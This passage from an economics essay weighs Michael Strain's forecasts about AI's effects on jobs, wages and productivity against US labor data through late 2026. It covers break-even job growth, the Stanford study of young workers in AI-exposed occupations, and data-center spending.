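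Last, Strain asks how quickly the technology is improving, because faster change causes more instability and makes it harder for people who lose their jobs to find new ones. Syverson writes that past booms raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and that the economy easily absorbed the effects on total employment. He warns that a boost of 5 to 10 points might be more than it could handle. The 5 or 6 percent growth Strain hopes for would be a boost of roughly 3 to 4 points over the recent pace, well above anything the economy has absorbed but below the range that worries Syverson. It would also take away some of the protection that workers would get from the gradual adoption Strain forecasts. If productivity grows by 6 percent a year, the economy has to sell 6 percent more each year to keep total working hours from falling.

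### Britain then and America now

Strain takes the harm from rapid change seriously. He notes that the British Industrial Revolution brought general hardship, that real wages plummeted in some occupations, and that many people who lost their jobs struggled for years to find others. He thinks Britain was not ready for mechanized factories. In his view, the United States handled the computer age of the late twentieth century "relatively well," partly because it had a social safety net and had given more people access to education. He infers that rich countries can now manage "even extremely rapid technological change."

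British growth was not especially fast by modern standards. Rinehart (2026) notes in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* that real GDP grew by 2.3 percent a year in its strongest period, when Dickens and Marx were writing in London. The American economy grew almost as fast between 2000 and 2025, at 2.2 percent a year. This somewhat helps Strain's case, because it suggests that Britain's misery had more to do with its institutions, and with which workers lost out, than with its overall growth rate. But the British example therefore cannot show how a modern country would cope with growth more than twice as fast.

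His American example has a similar weakness. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that the mix of occupations was more stable from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period in nearly 150 years of US labor market history. The country may have managed the computer age well partly because there was less disruption to manage. The decades from 1940 to 1970, when farm work was disappearing and clerical work was growing rapidly, would be a better example. Wage data from 1963 onward in Acemoglu's chapter in Brynjolfsson, Thierer and Acemoglu (2024), in *Navigating the Future of Work*, show that pay grew at similar rates for workers with different levels of education until 1980. Less educated workers' wages grew weakly after that, even though occupations were changing more slowly. The speed of change therefore seems to matter less than whether new technology creates enough demand for the workers it displaces.

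Research on people who lose their jobs also gives reason for caution. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the mass layoffs of the 1980s. Five or six years later, these workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. Most had found other work, so the unemployment rate would not have reflected their lower earnings. In most states, unemployment benefits last no more than about six months, so they help people while they look for work but do not make up for years of lower pay.

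Retraining has not filled the gap either. Adam Thierer, who opposes heavy regulation of technology and wrote another chapter of *Navigating the Future of Work*, quotes a 2019 report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers that found government training programs, except apprenticeships, "largely ineffective." The evidence does not support Strain's claim that existing policies could absorb the effects of growth at 5 or 6 percent, though he is surely right that losing a job is less dangerous in the United States today than it was in Britain in the 1790s.

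### His advice to governments

Strain wants the government to "get out of the way" of the technology itself. In the podcast, he praised the Clinton administration's hands-off approach to the internet in the 1990s and opposed micromanaging algorithms. He would rather policymakers encourage investment and research, try to anticipate where AI will cause disruption, and help as many people as possible keep taking part in economic life. He also wants a safety net strong enough "to make sure that nobody falls too far."

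He gave the Senate similar principles in 2023. The first was "Work is good," and he wanted policy to encourage participation in the economy. He said governments should smooth the disruption, but not by denying people the benefits of new technology. These principles rule out slowing AI down to protect existing jobs. They also suggest that he would prefer policies that help people into work to policies that support them without it, although he doesn't name a program, a budget or a level of benefits in either the statement or the interview. This omission matters because his case for very fast growth depends on how well such policies work.

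Brynjolfsson proposes a more specific measure in his chapter of *Navigating the Future of Work*. The US taxes labor at much higher rates than capital, which gives companies a reason to buy a machine even when an employee would do the job as cheaply before tax. He would tax the two equally, so that companies had less reason to choose automation over augmentation. Developers would remain free to build what they like, so the proposal is compatible with Strain's opposition to micromanaging the technology. It would also address how many people lose their jobs, whereas a safety net only helps them afterward.

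## What have jobs, wages and productivity done since 2023?

The US unemployment rate was about 3.6 percent in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 4.0 percent in November 2026. Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, notes that it rose from 4 percent to about 4.5 percent during 2025 and came back down in 2026. In November 2026, 6.9 million people were unemployed, 900,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*.

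Hiring has been much weaker. *'Welcome to the new zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000, and that official statisticians took another 78,000 off their estimates for the two previous months. A loss of 6,000 means little alone, because the survey behind these figures can reliably detect only changes of at least about 122,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But Wolfers puts the average gain over the past three months at only 47,000, about half of what the economy used to need to keep unemployment steady.

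Average hourly pay was $38.00 in October, about 16 percent more than in late 2022. Consumer prices rose by roughly 13 percent over the same period, so an hour's work buys perhaps 2 or 3 percent more than it did four years ago. But in the year to November, the purchasing power of pay fell, because pay rose by 3 percent, the slowest pace since May 2021, while inflation was near 4 percent.

Output per hour has grown faster than pay. It rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. After the 2008 financial crisis, it grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year. Real hourly wages fell over the past year, which does not fit Strain's prediction that pay will rise with productivity, but a burst of inflation unrelated to AI can also cut real pay.

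### How unemployment can fall while hiring stalls

Break-even job growth is the number of jobs an economy must add each month to hold its unemployment rate steady. Suppose the adult population grows by 100,000 in a month. If 62 percent of the additional people want to work and 4 percent of those cannot find a job, as in the existing population, the economy must add about 60,000 jobs. If the population does not grow, the economy does not need to add any.

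Break-even growth peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 and averaged about −3,000 in the last five months of 2025, according to Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas). The main reason was immigration. They estimate that 548,000 more unauthorized immigrants left the country in 2025 than entered it. Overall net migration was also negative that year and will probably stay negative in 2026, according to Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026). Baby boomers are also retiring, and Wolfers writes that the labor force has been shrinking since January 2025.

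Estimates of the break-even rate differ, partly because nobody knows exactly how many immigrants come and go. Some run as high as 77,000, while economists at the Federal Reserve Board put it near zero. The Fed economists concluded that employers are now almost as likely to cut jobs in a given month as to add them, even in a healthy economy, according to Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026). In November, for example, employment in the household survey rose by just 22,000, but the labor force shrank by 178,000, so the number of unemployed people fell by 200,000.

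There is little sign that many people have given up looking for work, which could also lower unemployment. In October, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 448,000 people who had stopped looking because they believed no jobs were available, equal to less than 0.3 percent of the labor force. Among people aged 25 to 54, who are mostly too old for college and too young to retire, 80.7 percent had jobs in March 2026, the same as the average for 2024, according to Employ America's *Estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey*.

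Still, a smaller population explains only part of the decline in the break-even rate. Cheremukhin and colleagues calculate that the rate would have been about 30,000 at the end of 2025 if the share of adults working or looking for work had stayed constant. They cannot tell how much of the drop in that share came from a weaker economy. If poor job prospects are keeping people out of the labor force, they are also lowering the break-even rate, which makes weak hiring look better than it is.

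Strain was right that the supply of workers would grow slowly, and it has slowed sooner and more sharply than in the forecast he cited. That forecast still had the population growing, whereas Wolfers thinks it may already be shrinking. But Strain expected this to cause a shortage of workers, which should lead employers to bid up pay and hire people who have been out of work for a long time. Instead, pay growth is slowing, and 28 percent of unemployed people have been jobless for at least 27 weeks. Laura Ullrich of the Indeed Hiring Lab told Lichtenberg that this is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. There is probably no shortage yet because the immigrants who left were also customers, so their departure reduced the demand for workers as well as the supply. A shortage may still develop. Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, expects unemployment to fall below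 4 percent in 2027 if job growth stays on trend.

The shrinking labor force also makes unemployment a poorer test of what Strain told the Senate. If AI had moderately reduced demand for workers since 2023, the drop in supply could have offset much of the effect on unemployment.

### Fewer jobs for workers in their early twenties

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment for some workers. The Stanford study was first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for other firms. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracks employment in each group by age, starting in November 2022.

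The researchers found no widespread job loss among workers of all ages combined. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three. If both sets of groups had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would now have 89 and the less exposed set 110. Since 89 is 19 percent less than 110, the researchers describe young workers' employment in exposed occupations as 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

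News reports in 2025 quoted a 13 percent decline, a figure from the first version of the study. It came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, so it is not directly comparable with the new one. By the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022. This harm may not raise unemployment, because a graduate who cannot find work as a junior analyst may take a restaurant job or stay in school. It is also small relative to the whole economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would equal about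 1 percent of employment in the sample. Strain could therefore be right about total unemployment while many young people have a much harder time starting a career.

Using Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do, the researchers also found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it more as a collaborator, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This fits the argument by OpenAI's economists, which Strain endorsed in April 2026, that exposure to AI alone is a poor guide to job losses.

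One possible explanation is that AI is good at "codified" knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but less good at what people learn through practice. Recent graduates have mostly codified knowledge. If this explanation is right, cutting junior jobs could cause trouble later, because those jobs give people the practice that makes them hard to replace.

Pay has changed much less than employment. The researchers found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, however, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of earnings in highly exposed professions. Strain's reasoning implies that workers who become more productive with AI should start to earn more, but these salary records do not yet show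 that.

### Is AI the cause?

Critics have offered other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates, and others pointed to remote work or to technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic, Fortune reported in June. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors therefore checked whether the gap shrinks when they compare occupations that are similar in other ways. The table shows, in percentage points, how employment of workers aged 22 to 25 changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

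| Differences between occupations that the estimate adjusts for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms changes the results very little. Interest rates and remote work also explain little of the gap, but adjusting for education cuts the estimate by half or more. With all three adjustments, the remaining decline is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In a separate study, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much more of the gap, possibly because they used online profiles and job postings instead of payroll records.

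If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people acquire in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimates are more accurate. But if something else hurt young graduates, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic, the smaller ones are more accurate. The researchers present the two as a range. They also found that among occupations that employ few graduates, employment fell in those most exposed to AI, so poor schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

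Another difficulty is that the decline began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in highly exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic, rising 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and has since fallen 30 points. The researchers reply that about 13 of those 30 points only reversed the boom. Exposed occupations were back to roughly their 2018 and 2019 relative position by November 2022, and the decline should have stopped there if the end of the boom were its only cause. It continued for more than three years, even after interest rates came down. This is a convincing answer to the idea that hiring was only returning to normal, but a weaker one to the possibility that demand for young office workers was already in a long decline for other reasons.

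The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the payroll records show a difference of 13.2 points between the most and least exposed occupations. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows only 2.2 points, and the true difference could be zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say the discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration, and that recent changes to the survey's population weights explain part of it. ADP's clients in the sample also tend to be large, so the study could overstate how much entry-level work has disappeared if young people are finding similar work at new, small companies.

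Studies with other designs have found less harm. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's study of chatbot users in Denmark detected no effect on pay or employment. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis compared local industries in the United States and also found no general harm from AI exposure. These results do not necessarily contradict the Stanford study, which found no widespread displacement. The Danish survey ended in 2024, before the American gap reached its present size, and a survey of people with jobs may miss those employers never hired.

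Brynjolfsson and his coauthors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Their evidence that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind at these firms is strong, but the evidence about how much of this is due to AI is much weaker. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of the same data, that July employment in highly exposed occupations was still 0.1 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with growth of 1.1 percent in the least exposed occupations.

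### Data centers and output per hour

AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, without making any worker more productive. When a technology company pays Americans to build a data center, their work counts toward GDP even if no one uses the building. The imported chips inside it add nothing, because statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $70 million on imports, GDP initially rises by $30 million.

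In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. Most of the money went to imports. Including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom raised his estimate to about 0.6 percent. This spending supports jobs, which helps explain why the labor market has held up, but it is not the gain in output per hour that Strain's pay forecast depends on.

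Productivity, or output per hour, grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is how much it would grow in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace. Productivity rose by 2.1 percent over the full year, so it must have grown at an annual rate of about 1.6 percent in the other three quarters, close to its pace after the financial crisis. Quarterly figures vary too much to show whether growth has picked up.

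In the same quarter, unit labor costs (what employers pay workers per unit of output) fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. Hourly compensation must therefore have grown at a rate of about 2.9 percent, more slowly than productivity. One quarter is weak evidence, but if unit labor costs kept falling while prices kept rising, workers would receive a shrinking share of what they produce, an outcome Acemoglu and Johnson warn about.

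AI's contribution to productivity is hard to detect because it could easily be small. The Stanford researchers cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use AI. If half the workforce saved 2.8 percent of its working time, as the Danish chatbot users did, and spent all the saved time producing more, output per hour would rise by 1.4 percent. Over nearly four years, that is less than 0.4 percentage points a year, and productivity growth often fluctuates by more than that. Better tools may now save more time, but many workers probably don't turn all of it into extra output.

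A Federal Reserve paper that drew attention in November found little role for AI in the recent upturn, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large." Both are consistent with Strain's forecast of a slow start, but productivity growth would have to more than double from its pace over the past year to reach the 5 percent he hopes for.
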